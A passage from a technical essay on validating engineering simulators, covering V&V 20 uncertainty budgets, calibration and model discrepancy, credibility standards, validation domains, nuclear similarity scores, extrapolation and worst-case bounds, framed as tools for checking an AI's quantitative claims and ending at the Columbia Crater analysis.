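ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20, contains a method for dealing with this. ASME reaffirmed it in 2021. Despite its title, the arithmetic works for any single measured number. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, starts from the idea that an error is a value minus the true value. If *T* is the true drop, the simulation result *S* and the measurement *D* are

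$$S = T + \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}}, \qquad D = T + \delta_D.$$

The modelling error, δ_model, comes from the equations and their assumptions, such as a perfectly rigid wall. The other terms are the errors from the inputs, from the numerical solution and from the measurement. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown truth:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + (\delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D).$$

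The engineer wants to know δ_model but can observe only *E*. For the errors in brackets, the engineer estimates a typical size, called a standard uncertainty and written *u*. If these errors are independent, they combine as

$$u_{\text{val}}^2 = u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2.$$

The grid convergence index gave a 95% band of about 0.06 mm, or roughly two standard uncertainties, so *u*_num is 0.03 mm. To find the input uncertainty, the engineer works out how strongly the result depends on each input. The drop varies with the inverse cube of the arm's thickness, so a 1% uncertainty in thickness (0.05 mm in a 5 mm arm) produces a 3% uncertainty in the drop, or 0.30 mm. With many uncertain inputs, the engineer can add the squares of their effects or run the simulator many times with randomly varied inputs. The gauge and repeated loadings give a *u*_D of 0.20 mm.

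| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | Share of *u*_val² |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solution | 0.03 mm | 1% |
| Inputs | 0.30 mm | 69% |
| Measurement | 0.20 mm | 31% |

The total uncertainty, *u*_val, is about 0.36 mm, and *E* is −0.45 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the modelling error lies within 2*u*_val of *E*, between −1.17 and +0.27 mm, with about 95% confidence.

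For this bracket and load, the simulator's equations probably don't underestimate the drop by more than about 1.2 mm or overestimate it by more than about 0.3 mm. The most likely error is an underestimate of about half a millimetre. The interval includes zero, so the comparison doesn't show that the equations are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are right either. An engineer who needs the drop to within 2 mm can be fairly confident that the equations are accurate enough, but this experiment can't determine whether they are accurate to within 0.5 mm.

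Coleman describes two clearer cases. If *E* is much larger than *u*_val, the modelling error is probably about equal to *E*. If *E* is no larger than *u*_val, the modelling error is probably no bigger than the other errors, and the experiment is not precise enough to show more about it. The bracket falls between these cases.

*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates an error and is not a pass-or-fail exercise. If a simulator passed whenever *E* was smaller than *u*_val, it could pass because the measurement was bad. With a very poor gauge, for example, *u*_D might be 1 mm, and *E* would then be well inside the uncertainty.

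The breakdown also shows which uncertainty is worth reducing. A finer grid would barely reduce *u*_val because the numerical error contributes so little. A micrometer that cut the input uncertainty to 0.10 mm would reduce *u*_val to 0.23 mm. If *E* stayed at −0.45 mm, zero would then be right at the edge of the interval, and the engineer would have decent evidence that something was missing from the equations.

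In a worked example of this kind of follow-up, V&V 20 compares a simulation of a finned-tube heat exchanger with measured heat flow, then repeats the comparison with the simulation changed to allow for imperfect contact between the fins and the tube. In the bracket, the joint at the wall could be a similar source of error. If the arm tilted there by a little over 0.002 radian (0.13°), the free end would drop by an extra 0.45 mm.

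The square-root formula fails when errors are correlated. If the engineer uses the same faulty ruler to set up the simulation and take the measurement, the ruler's error affects both results and may partly cancel when they are compared. V&V 20 has a separate procedure for such cases, but the engineer has to notice the correlation to know to use it.

A simulator can also match some quantities in an experiment and not others. Clementi and Barba compared their simulator with measurements of how tiny pillars of silicon carbide reflect infrared light. The simulator matched the positions of the strongest resonance and two others, but not those of some weaker ones. Calling this simulator "validated" without naming the quantity of interest would be misleading. They also got mixed results when they tried to reproduce another group's simulations, and they couldn't explain the differences because the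 original paper gave almost no details of its simulation setup.

### Comparing whole distributions

A workshop that makes hundreds of brackets will find that they don't all drop by the same amount, because thickness and steel vary a little. The engineer may then want to know whether the simulator reproduces the spread as well as the average. One common measure is the area metric:

$$d = \int \left| F_S(x) - F_D(x) \right| dx.$$

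*F*_S(*x*) is the share of simulated drops no larger than *x*, and *F*_D(*x*) is the same share for the measured drops. Both rise from 0 to 1 as *x* increases, and *d* is the area between their curves. *d* has the same unit as *x*, in this case millimetres.

When there are equal numbers of simulated and measured results, the engineer can calculate the area more quickly by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between matching entries. Suppose four brackets drop by 10.1, 10.3, 10.5 and 10.7 mm, and four simulations with slightly varied inputs give 9.8, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 mm. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 mm, so the area is 0.45 mm. If another simulator gives 10.4 mm every time, its average equals the measured average, but the area is still 0.2 mm because its results don't reproduce the variation between brackets.

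The metric has drawbacks. With only four measurements, chance alone would leave some area between the curves even for a perfect simulator. Errors in the gauge also widen the measured spread, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

The choice of method can affect what counts as the simulator's error. Eça, Dowding and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures*, applied two ASME procedures to the same problem, a hollow, tapered beam similar to the bracket. The beam was clamped at one end, with some give in the clamp and some variation in the material's stiffness. The procedures involve different choices and led to different descriptions of the modelling error. A validation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the engineers calculated it.

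Engineers may also need to compare a simulator with many measurements at once, taken at different places or times or of different quantities. ASME (2026) lists a 2024 supplement to V&V 20 for this purpose. The supplement can handle uncertainties that several measurements share, which matters because ten readings from one badly adjusted gauge share its error and so are not independent evidence.

### Discrepancy and calibration

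V&V 20 estimates the modelling error at one set of conditions. Engineers often have measurements at several loads or temperatures and would like to know how the error changes between them. The best-known statistical treatment comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In a simplified form, their equation for measurement number *i* is

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

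Here *z* is the measured value, *x* stands for the known conditions, such as the load, and η is the simulator's output. The symbol θ stands for parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as the stiffness of this batch of steel, and ε is the measurement error. The new term, δ(*x*), is the discrepancy, the difference that would remain even if every parameter had its best possible value. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown smooth curve and estimate it together with the parameters.

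*Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives a simple example of discrepancy between a simulator and reality. A ball starts at a height of 8 metres, moving downwards at 1 metre per second, with gravity of 10 metres per second squared and some air resistance. The simulator leaves out air resistance, so no choice of starting speed and gravity can make its curve match the real fall at every moment.

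Suppose an engineer ignores the discrepancy and adjusts gravity until the simulator gives the correct height after one second. The fitted value is about 7.0, when the true value is 10, because weaker gravity compensates for the missing air resistance. The simulator is now exactly right at one second, but its ball hits the ground after 1.38 seconds, while the real one lands after 1.52. More measurements would only make the engineer more certain of a wrong value for gravity, because the simulator can't fit the data with the right one.

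Including the discrepancy makes the estimate more cautious but creates a new difficulty, because the data show only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. In the bracket, either a tilt of a little over 0.002 radian at the wall or steel 4% less stiff than the engineer assumed would explain the 0.45 mm gap. Statisticians call this nonidentifiability, and O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists it among the problems with simple treatments of discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the method can give unreasonable parameter estimates.

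Measurements under different conditions can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. If the engineer halves the length of the arm, it should drop by 1.30 mm if the steel is softer and by 1.36 mm if the joint tilts. That difference is far too small to detect with a gauge that has an uncertainty of 0.20 mm. It would be better to stretch a strip of the same steel in a testing machine and measure its stiffness directly, or to put a second gauge next to the wall. Both add information that the original experiment doesn't contain.

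Engineers can investigate some sources of discrepancy by changing the simulator, for example by replacing the rigid wall with springs and seeing how much the result changes. This only works for effects they have thought of. If the paint on the bracket affected the result, experiments with a simulator that doesn't model paint would not reveal it.

Calibration is often sensible and sometimes unavoidable, but the resulting fit is not a test of the simulator. If the engineer lowers the steel's stiffness from 200,000 to about 191,000 newtons per square millimetre, the simulator gives 10.40 mm and *E* falls to zero. This agreement is no evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the engineer chose the stiffness to produce it. Roache counts a comparison as validation only if its data were not used in the tuning.

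In practice, calibration and testing can be difficult to keep separate. A common procedure is to calibrate on half of the data and test on the other half. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, observe that the test usually goes badly and the scientists then adjust the parameters again, which turns the second half into calibration data too. Anyone relying on a simulator should therefore ask what its developers changed after seeing each set of measurements.

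### How much evidence a use requires

A measured error alone cannot show whether a simulator is good enough, because an error of half a millimetre is harmless in a bookshelf but may be serious in a machine tool. Clementi and Barba list principles that tie every validation to a particular intended use. Roache disagrees. He would have engineers measure the accuracy first and leave the question of whether it is sufficient to each project. He points out that in 2008 people were still testing simulators against turbulent-flow measurements from 1985, and the experimenters could hardly have had those uses in mind.

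The disagreement has limited practical effect, because on either view someone must compare the simulator's accuracy with what the decision requires. The ASME standard for medical devices, now called VVUQ 40, offers a way to decide how much evidence to demand. ASME says the required credibility depends on how heavily a decision relies on the simulator and on what happens if the decision is wrong. ASME's March 2026 list still includes the 2018 edition as the current one.

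If a bracket that holds a lamp above an operating table fails, the consequences are severe. But if the manufacturer hangs a test weight on every bracket before it leaves the factory, the decision relies only a little on the simulator. If the manufacturer skips this test and relies on the simulation, the same simulator needs far stronger evidence: a proper grid study, independent measurements of the steel, and experiments on several brackets with the real wall fixing.

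In 2026 ASME added a worked example, VVUQ 40.1, about the tibial tray, the metal plate at the top of the shin in an artificial knee. Engineers use the simulator to identify which size of tray is the worst case for metal fatigue, then physically test that size. A wrong choice could still let a weak design through, but a tray has to pass the physical test before anyone relies on the design.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes much the same approach in its final guidance, from November 2023, on simulations in applications for medical devices. Companies state the question the simulation is supposed to answer, then rate the risk by how much the simulator influences the decision and how serious an error would be. The guidance treats a good fit to calibration data as a separate kind of evidence from validation. It covers simulators based on physics or known mechanisms, not purely data-driven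 ones, so a company couldn't use it to justify a neural network that had only learned to imitate a simulator.

NASA's standard for simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The agency issued it in 2008 and published a second revision in 2024. The standard weighs a simulation's influence on a decision against the consequences of a bad decision. Project teams rate the simulation on several factors, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data and how much the results change when the inputs change slightly. The person making the decision receives these ratings along with the results. Separate ratings, unlike a single overall grade, let decision-makers see when a simulator has excellent numerical accuracy but almost no experimental support.

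Applying these documents still takes judgement, because none of them gives a formula for turning a level of risk into a number of experiments. A company that wants its device on the market also has an interest in rating the risk as low. The documents may be useful mainly because they make people write down how much they are relying on the simulator before they see whether its results are convenient.

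### Whether validation is possible at all

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify or validate a simulation of a natural system. They were writing about earth science, including simulations of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they worried that these words led politicians to expect more than the science could deliver. They use "verification" to mean showing that something is true, a much stronger meaning than engineers give it.

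Their argument begins with the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is a closed system because everything relevant is on the page. A groundwater simulation is open because it depends on rock properties that scientists have measured in only a few places, and on assumptions about everything in between. If its prediction fails, the main theory or any of these assumptions may be wrong.

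A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because different simulations can give the same output and two errors can cancel, as they did in some of the power predictions for the wind turbine. Oreskes and colleagues add that a theory isn't necessarily true just because an observation it implies occurs. Scientists can only confirm a simulation, which means that each successful and varied test makes it more likely to be sound. Even then, small errors in the inputs may grow over a long period, or the natural system may change.

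The logic is correct, but it applies to all empirical science. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, reply that statisticians have long known that no test can prove a hypothesis. A test can only fail to reject it. They propose to describe validation as a gradual gain or loss of trust:

$$\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} = F(p, q; c).$$

*V* is the trust in a simulator before or after an experiment, *p* measures how well its prediction fits the new data, *q* measures the same fit for all rival explanations, and *c* is the novelty of the experiment. *F* is greater than 1 when the experiment raises trust and less than 1 when it lowers it. A test with a different joint is much more novel than a tenth test of the same bracket.

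This is a helpful way to think about evidence, but it is less precise than it looks. Sornette and colleagues admit that the novelty of an experiment is mainly a matter of expert judgement, and that judging it well requires some understanding of the physics that is in doubt. Two experts could therefore apply the formula to the same experiments and reach quite different levels of trust.

The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can make a simulation more probable, and Sornette and colleagues accept that evidence never makes one certain. They disagree about whether "validation" is a fair name for the process. The public may well take the word to mean more than engineers intend, so reporting a simulator's measured error is safer than just calling it validated.

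A separate worry is that nobody can follow what a simulator does, because a run may involve billions of steps, too many for a person to check. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. If a justified belief requires someone to survey every step behind it, nobody is justified in believing the results of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that requirement. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine has made a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine is much weaker evidence about the next one.

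People can likewise come to trust a simulator through its results and tests. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different simulators, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They regard expert opinion alone as weak because it can be idiosyncratic. Verification and validation are stronger because they rely on mathematics and measurement.

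Durán and Formanek also add to Goldman's theory that the methods used to show a simulator is reliable must themselves have support. In the bracket example, the engineer needs some reason to trust the gauge, and the gauge's maker needs some reason to trust the instrument used to adjust it. Durán and Formanek concede that they can't say where this chain ends. Engineers face the same problem with every measuring instrument, and in practice they stop when further checks no longer change the answer.

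Agreement between simulators is probably the weakest of their sources, apart from expert opinion. Their example is two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing groups, and they suggest that similar results support both. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) quotes a Sandia report that calls using such comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". The Sandia position seems better, because two simulators can share a wrong assumption or faulty inputs, and the two influenza simulations did share their starting conditions. Comparing simulators can still help find mistakes, since at least one must be wrong if they disagree.

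Reliability in this sense also depends on a record of similar cases. Engineers can load hundreds of brackets and count how often the simulator's predictions are close, although they still have to decide which other brackets are similar enough for the record to apply. Nobody can build hundreds of waste repositories and watch them for thousands of years, so the objection from Oreskes and colleagues still mostly holds for simulations of that kind.

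## The validation domain: which conditions the tests cover

A simulator's record with past brackets is useful for a new bracket only if the new one is similar enough. The validation domain is the range of conditions and quantities in which engineers have compared a simulator with experiments. Anyone using a simulator to check an AI's claim therefore has to ask whether the claim lies inside that domain. If it lies outside, the simulator itself may be wrong, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

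### Conditions and quantities

Suppose an engineer hangs loads from 20 brackets, and the simulator predicts how far each arm drops to within 3%. These tests cover certain loads, sizes, steels and temperatures, but only one quantity of interest, the drop. They are no evidence that the simulator can predict cracking, even under the same conditions. The drop depends on the stiffness of the whole arm, but a crack often starts at a scratch too small to affect the drop, so a simulator that ignored cracks could pass all 20 tests.

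*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) argues that a particular prediction can be valid, but that it makes no sense to call a simulator valid in general. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but engineers rely on it all the time because its errors don't significantly affect their predictions.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four domains that are easy to confuse. Its example is a simulation of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, where scientists don't know how much friction there is between the ice and the ground.

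| Domain | What the simulator predicts |
|---|---|
| Verification | The full state of an ice sheet in simple problems with known solutions |
| Calibration | The speed of the glacier's surface, assuming steady conditions |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the ground and floats, moved over the last decade |
| Application | The change in the glacier's mass by 2100 |

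With each row, the physics gets more complicated and the data scarcer. Scientists adjust the friction until the simulated surface speeds match the measured ones, so those speeds can't also test the simulator, but the grounding line can. The application still differs from the validation in the quantity predicted, the time span and probably the climate. If an AI predicted how far the grounding line will move next year, the simulator would be a reasonable check. If it predicted the glacier's mass in 2100, the simulator would provide little more than another prediction to compare with it.

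### Ranges, hulls and regimes

The simplest way to describe a validation domain is to list the range of each parameter, but those ranges can include combinations far from any test. Suppose the bracket tests covered loads from 50 to 250 newtons and temperatures from −10 to 40 °C, but the engineer tested all the heavy loads in winter and all the light ones in summer. A claim about 240 newtons at 38 °C is inside both ranges, even though no test comes close to that combination.

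The engineer can catch this mistake with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the test points. With two parameters, the hull is like a rubber band stretched around pins on a chart, one pin for each test. The point for the hot bracket with the heavy load falls outside the band.

With many parameters, tests can cover most of each parameter's range but only a small part of the possible combinations. For ten parameters, the possible combinations form a ten-dimensional box. If the tests cover 80% of every range, they fill at most 0.8¹⁰ of the box, or about 11%. To fill half of it, they would have to cover about 93% of every range. An engineer who tests each parameter at its lowest and highest values, while keeping the other nine in the middle, covers 100% of every range with 20 tests. But the convex hull of those tests fills only 1/10! of the box, less than one part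 in three million.

Most of the ten parameters may hardly matter. The engineer can vary each input in the simulator, see how much the result changes, and leave out those with almost no effect. This simplifies the problem a lot, but it can't reveal that the simulator wrongly ignores an input such as temperature. A hull can also contain large gaps between tests, so a claim inside it may still be far from any test.

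Another danger is a sudden change in the physics, which engineers call a change of regime. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which a small steel ball hits a steel plate at high speed. Below a certain speed, the ballistic limit, the ball makes no hole. According to the paper's formula, this limit is about 1.0 km/s for a plate 1.5 mm thick and 2.3 km/s for one 2.7 mm thick, if the ball hits squarely. The paper considers speeds from 2.1 to 2.8 km/s, so the ball makes a hole under most of the conditions, but not when it hits the thickest plates at the lowest speeds. Tests in which the ball goes through would therefore be poor evidence about a thick plate at 2.2 km/s, even though that speed and thickness are both within the ranges considered.

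Dimensionless numbers (ratios whose units cancel) often mark such boundaries. In the ball experiments, the ratio is the speed divided by the ballistic limit, and the regime changes at 1. For a bracket, one such ratio is the stress at the wall divided by the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently. The 5 mm arm of common structural steel had a ratio of 480/250, or 1.9, under its 300-newton load. Tests with ratios below 1 provide no evidence of how far that arm will bend.

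Dimensionless numbers can also show that a claim is closer to the tests than it looks. For example, the 5 mm arm of high-strength steel drops by 10 mm under 234 newtons. An arm with twice the length, width and thickness, carrying four times the load, may be outside every tested range. Yet its proportions and stress are the same, and the textbook formula gives exactly twice the drop. Tests on the small arm are therefore good evidence about how the large one bends, but weaker evidence about its bolts, which have to resist eight times the turning force.

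### A similarity score from nuclear safety

Analysts in nuclear criticality safety measure similarity more systematically. They work to prevent accidental chain reactions when people store, ship or process nuclear material. Their simulators calculate *k*eff, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. When *k*eff is 1, the chain reaction sustains itself. Most of the facilities that ran criticality safety experiments have closed, so analysts rely heavily on an international handbook of about 5,000 past experiments. They have to decide which of these resemble the shipment or store they are assessing.

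They traditionally compare materials, neutron energies and the ratio of hydrogen to fissile atoms. NRC's *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation*, a 2025 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains a newer method. In this field, most of a simulator's error comes from its nuclear data, such as the probability that a uranium nucleus will absorb a passing neutron. If two systems depend on the same uncertain data in the same way, the simulator should have about the same error in both. The similarity coefficient measures how far this is true:

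$$c_k = \frac{S_A\,C\,S_B^{T}}{\sqrt{S_A\,C\,S_A^{T}}\;\sqrt{S_B\,C\,S_B^{T}}}.$$

The application is the system the analyst wants to know about, and *S*_A lists the percentage change in its *k*eff for a 1% change in each item of nuclear data. *S*_B is the same list for an experiment, and *C* is a table of the uncertainties in the data and their correlations. The result is a correlation coefficient, so a score of 1 means errors in the data would affect the two systems in the same proportions.

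The same arithmetic works for brackets. Suppose there are two independent sources of error: the steel's stiffness, which could change the predicted drop by 3%, and the give in the joint at the wall, which could change it by 1%. For an arm half as long, the figures are 3% and 2%. For an arm twice as thick they are 3% and 8%, because a thick arm bends so little that the joint matters much more. The short arm's similarity to the original is

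$$c = \frac{3\times3 + 1\times2}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2+2^2}} \approx 0.96,$$

while the thick arm scores only 0.63. An engineer judging by eye might well have chosen the thick one, which has the right length.

Analysts usually treat a score of 0.9 or more as high similarity and one between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginal similarity. In 2006, when people had little experience with the method, NRC staff asked for stricter scores of 0.95 and 0.9. The cut-offs are partly conventional. In the studies behind them, the predicted error began to behave differently somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, but the exact point varied by system. *Reassessing the Origins and Contemporary Relevance of ck Acceptability Parameters* (2025) revisits the basis for the cut-offs.

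The scores can distinguish between experiments that look alike. The NRC report compares a storage cask for used reactor fuel with two experiments on uranium rods in water, which score 0.89 and 0.64. The second-largest source of uncertainty in the cask is how readily uranium-238 captures neutrons, which isn't among the top five sources in the lower-scoring experiment.

When few experiments are similar enough, analysts add a safety margin. An NRC report from 1999 recommended at least 20 experiments with scores of 0.8 or higher, though this number came from one statistical method and may not suit other methods. According to the 2025 report, guidance is lacking when no experiment reaches 0.8. The report suggests using the most similar experiments available and lowering the permitted *k*eff by an extra amount, which the analyst must justify.

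The calculation is clearer when the experiments lack a particular material. In the report's example, the package contains uranium hexafluoride and no suitable experiment contains fluorine. The uncertainty in the fluorine data could shift *k*eff by 0.00077. Multiplying this by 1.96, for 95% confidence, gives a margin of 0.00151. *An approach for validating actinide and fission product burnup credit criticality safety* (2014) recommends a simpler rule for some of the substances that build up in used fuel, a bias of 1.5% of their total effect on *k*eff.

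Such margins seem cautious for common materials. In 140 experiments with low-enriched uranium rods, the simulator's average error was 0.00044, although it could have been about 0.00677 given the data uncertainties. But uranium dominates that comparison, so it hardly tests the uncertainty for fluorine. The margin for a missing material therefore has the least evidence behind it. For chlorine, the NRC report mentions a study in which two estimates of the data uncertainty led to margins that differed by about 0.0001 for one system and by more than 0.002 for another.

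The method would be harder to use in fields where nobody has catalogued the sources of error so thoroughly. It can't detect an effect that is missing from the list. If the wall behind the bracket also flexes and the engineer hasn't listed that effect, two brackets could score 0.96 and still have quite different errors.

### When extrapolation is justified

A simulator can sometimes handle a claim that lies outside the tested conditions. Oliver and colleagues point out that most simulators of physical systems combine very reliable theory, such as Newton's laws, with less reliable components, such as a formula for how a material stretches. Extrapolation can be reasonable if each less reliable component stays within its tested range, even when the system as a whole is outside the tested conditions.

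Their example is a new building. Nobody has tested one with this shape and these loads, but the formula for the steel depends only on local conditions such as temperature and strain (how much the material stretches relative to its length). The engineer runs the simulation and finds the highest strain anywhere in the building. If tests on small samples of the steel went beyond that strain, the formula is still within its tested range.

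The engineer must also check that the experiments tested whatever the prediction depends on. Suppose the prediction is very sensitive to the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, but none of the measured quantities are. The simulator could then match every experiment and still get the prediction wrong. The same sensitivity to the speed of light would be harmless, because physicists already know its value.

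Estimating the error of an extrapolation is more difficult. Kennedy and O'Hagan add a discrepancy term to the simulator's output, which works for a quantity that engineers can measure. But knowing the error in a measured quantity *y* doesn't reveal the error in a different, unmeasured quantity *q*. Oliver and colleagues instead put the uncertainty inside the weak component, where the error begins. If τ is the component's usual formula, ε its uncertain error and *u* the state of the system, then

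$$y = Y(u,\ \tau + \varepsilon), \qquad q = Q(u,\ \tau + \varepsilon).$$

*Y* and *Q* are the calculations that give the two quantities, and *u* also depends on τ + ε. Because the same ε appears in both equations, measurements of *y* provide information about the error in *q*.

The researchers test this on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion. They want to predict the highest speed that a mass of 5 units reaches after its release, using only measured positions of masses of 1 and 2 units. Newton's second law is the reliable theory, and the formulas for the spring and the damper are the weak components. The damper's formula is wrong because it assumes constant resistance, whereas in the invented "real" system the damper's fluid warms up as it moves, which changes the resistance. The researchers then ask what an engineer could conclude with three different amounts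 of knowledge.

An engineer who trusts the formulas only has to find the spring's stiffness and the damper's resistance. Fitting them to the data for mass 1 gives very precise values. The simulator's positions are close to the measurements, but at several points in time the gap is much larger than measurement noise can explain. If the fitted simulator were correct, gaps this large would occur at most about once in a million times. Oliver and colleagues reject the simulator for this use even though its errors are small, because the engineer can't estimate how large they would be for mass 5.

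Now suppose the engineer suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The engineer could let the resistance vary at random, by just enough to cover the measurements. But without an explanation for the variation, the engineer has no reason to expect it to be the same, or smaller, for a heavier mass. Oliver and colleagues don't allow extrapolation in this case either.

Finally, suppose someone notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses its energy more slowly, so it should heat the fluid less and make the resistance vary less. If so, the variation needed for mass 1 is more than enough for mass 5, and the predicted uncertainty will be conservative. The engineer can test this with mass 2. A simulator with varying resistance, fitted to mass 1, also agrees well with the data for mass 2, which were not used in the fit. A separate fit to mass 2 needs about 44% less variation,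 as the explanation implies. The engineer then predicts the top speed for mass 5, and the true value is well within the predicted range.

The last two engineers have the same equations and measurements, and only the observation about the warm damper makes the extrapolation defensible. This is a persuasive argument for requiring an explanation of a simulator's errors as well as a record of them. But the example is limited evidence that the method works in practice. The researchers invented the system and gave it only one fault, and the step from mass 1 to mass 2 is much smaller than the step to mass 5. They also admit that the method may miss an effect nobody has thought of.

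### Worst-case bounds

Owhadi and colleagues take a more cautious approach, which they call optimal uncertainty quantification. They calculate the highest and lowest probabilities consistent with what the engineer knows, rather than estimating a single probability.

Suppose an AI claims that no more than 5% of a workshop's brackets will drop by 13 mm or more. If the engineer knows only that the average drop is 10 mm and that no bracket moves upwards, as many as 77% could drop by 13 mm while the rest don't move at all. Real brackets wouldn't behave this way, but nothing the engineer has stated rules it out. If the engineer also knows that no two brackets' drops differ by more than 4 mm, then at worst a quarter of the brackets drop by 13 mm and the rest by 9 mm, and at best none reach 13 mm. The true share could be anywhere from 0 to 25%, so the engineer still can't tell whether the AI is right.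 If no two drops differ by more than 3 mm, the claim must be true, because even one bracket dropping by 13 mm would push the average above 10 mm.

Owhadi and colleagues apply this to the steel ball and ask how often it might fail to make a hole. A standard inequality, using the average size of the hole and the most that each input can change it, gives an upper limit of 66.4%. The best possible limit from the same information is 43.7%. It falls to 37.9% if the engineer knows the formula for the size of the hole, and to 28.0% if the ball always hits at 30 degrees. If the engineer knows that every value in the inputs' ranges is equally likely, the probability of failure is 3.8%. The difference between 28.0% and 3.8% comes from missing information rather than a loose calculation.

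Oliver and colleagues' approach gives a more useful answer, a single range of likely values, but the engineer has to accept an explanation such as the warming damper. Worst-case bounds need no such explanation if the stated assumptions cover the truth. They fail if an assumption is false, for example if the engineer applies a physical law where it no longer holds. They also take a lot of computing. Each limit that used the formula for the hole required roughly 15,000 to 23,000 evaluations, which would be impractical with a simulator that takes days per run.

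The bounds would often be too wide to help check an AI's claims. But a claim outside them would be wrong in every case consistent with the assumptions, which is much stronger evidence than a mismatch with one simulation.

### A procedure for deciding

These methods suggest a procedure that an engineer could follow for each claim. As with building the simulation, the engineer should finish the procedure before learning the AI's answer, because it would otherwise be tempting to declare an awkward result outside the validation domain.

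1. Write down the quantity of interest and the conditions, then collect the experiments that measured this quantity and that nobody used for calibration.
2. Calculate the numbers that mark a change of regime. If no experiment is in the same regime as the claim, or if errors in the inputs could move the claim across a boundary, go to step 4.
3. Leave out parameters that have almost no effect, and check whether the experiments surround the claim in the remaining ones taken together. If they do, and several are very similar to it, for example with a score of 0.9 or more, the claim is **inside**.
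4. If it isn't, list the simulator's weak components. The claim is **outside with justified extrapolation** if each component stays within its own tested range, the experiments were sensitive to it, and any known error has an explanation that has survived a test. The engineer should then use a wider uncertainty.
5. Otherwise the claim is **outside**, and a mismatch with the simulator doesn't count against the AI. The engineer can run a new experiment or see whether worst-case bounds settle the question.

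Suppose the engineer has tested many 5 mm arms of high-strength steel, 150 to 250 mm long, under loads of 100 to 300 newtons. Separate tests cover stretched samples of the steel and bolted joints of several sizes.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop of a 200 mm arm under 234 newtons | Inside | Similar arms on all sides |
| Drop of an arm twice as large in every direction, under 936 newtons | Outside with justified extrapolation | Same stress and proportions, and the joint tests cover the larger turning force |
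| Drop of a 200 mm arm of common structural steel under 300 newtons | Outside | The steel deforms permanently, and no test covers this |
| Whether the 200 mm arm cracks after a million loadings | Outside | No experiment measured cracking |

Without the joint tests, the claim about the larger arm would also fall outside the validation domain, no matter how accurately the simulator predicts the steel's bending.

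## Failures of simulators used outside their tested range

Engineers sometimes use a simulator outside its validation domain because the question is urgent or nobody can run the right experiment. This went badly wrong in the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in a US attempt to ignite fusion fuel with lasers, and in the design of a Norwegian gas platform. These cases are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often extrapolation fails. But people later learned what really happened in each case, so we can ask what an engineer would have concluded about an AI's prediction by checking it against the same simulator.

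### *Columbia* and the Crater tool

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The crew would be in orbit for about two weeks, and engineers on the ground had to work out whether the shuttle could survive re-entry. Analysts at Boeing turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

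$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}.$$

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, and *L*, *d* and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S*_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

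Engineers had tested the Crater formula with ice in 1978 and with foam in 1979 and 1999. No test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), and each hit a single tile rather than a group of tiles like those on the shuttle. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could ever hit the shuttle. In these tests, Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it conservative.

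The analysts used launch footage to make two estimates of the size of the foam that hit *Columbia*. The larger estimate, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, is 640 times the volume of the biggest test piece. The Board's best estimate was 400 times the volume of that test piece.

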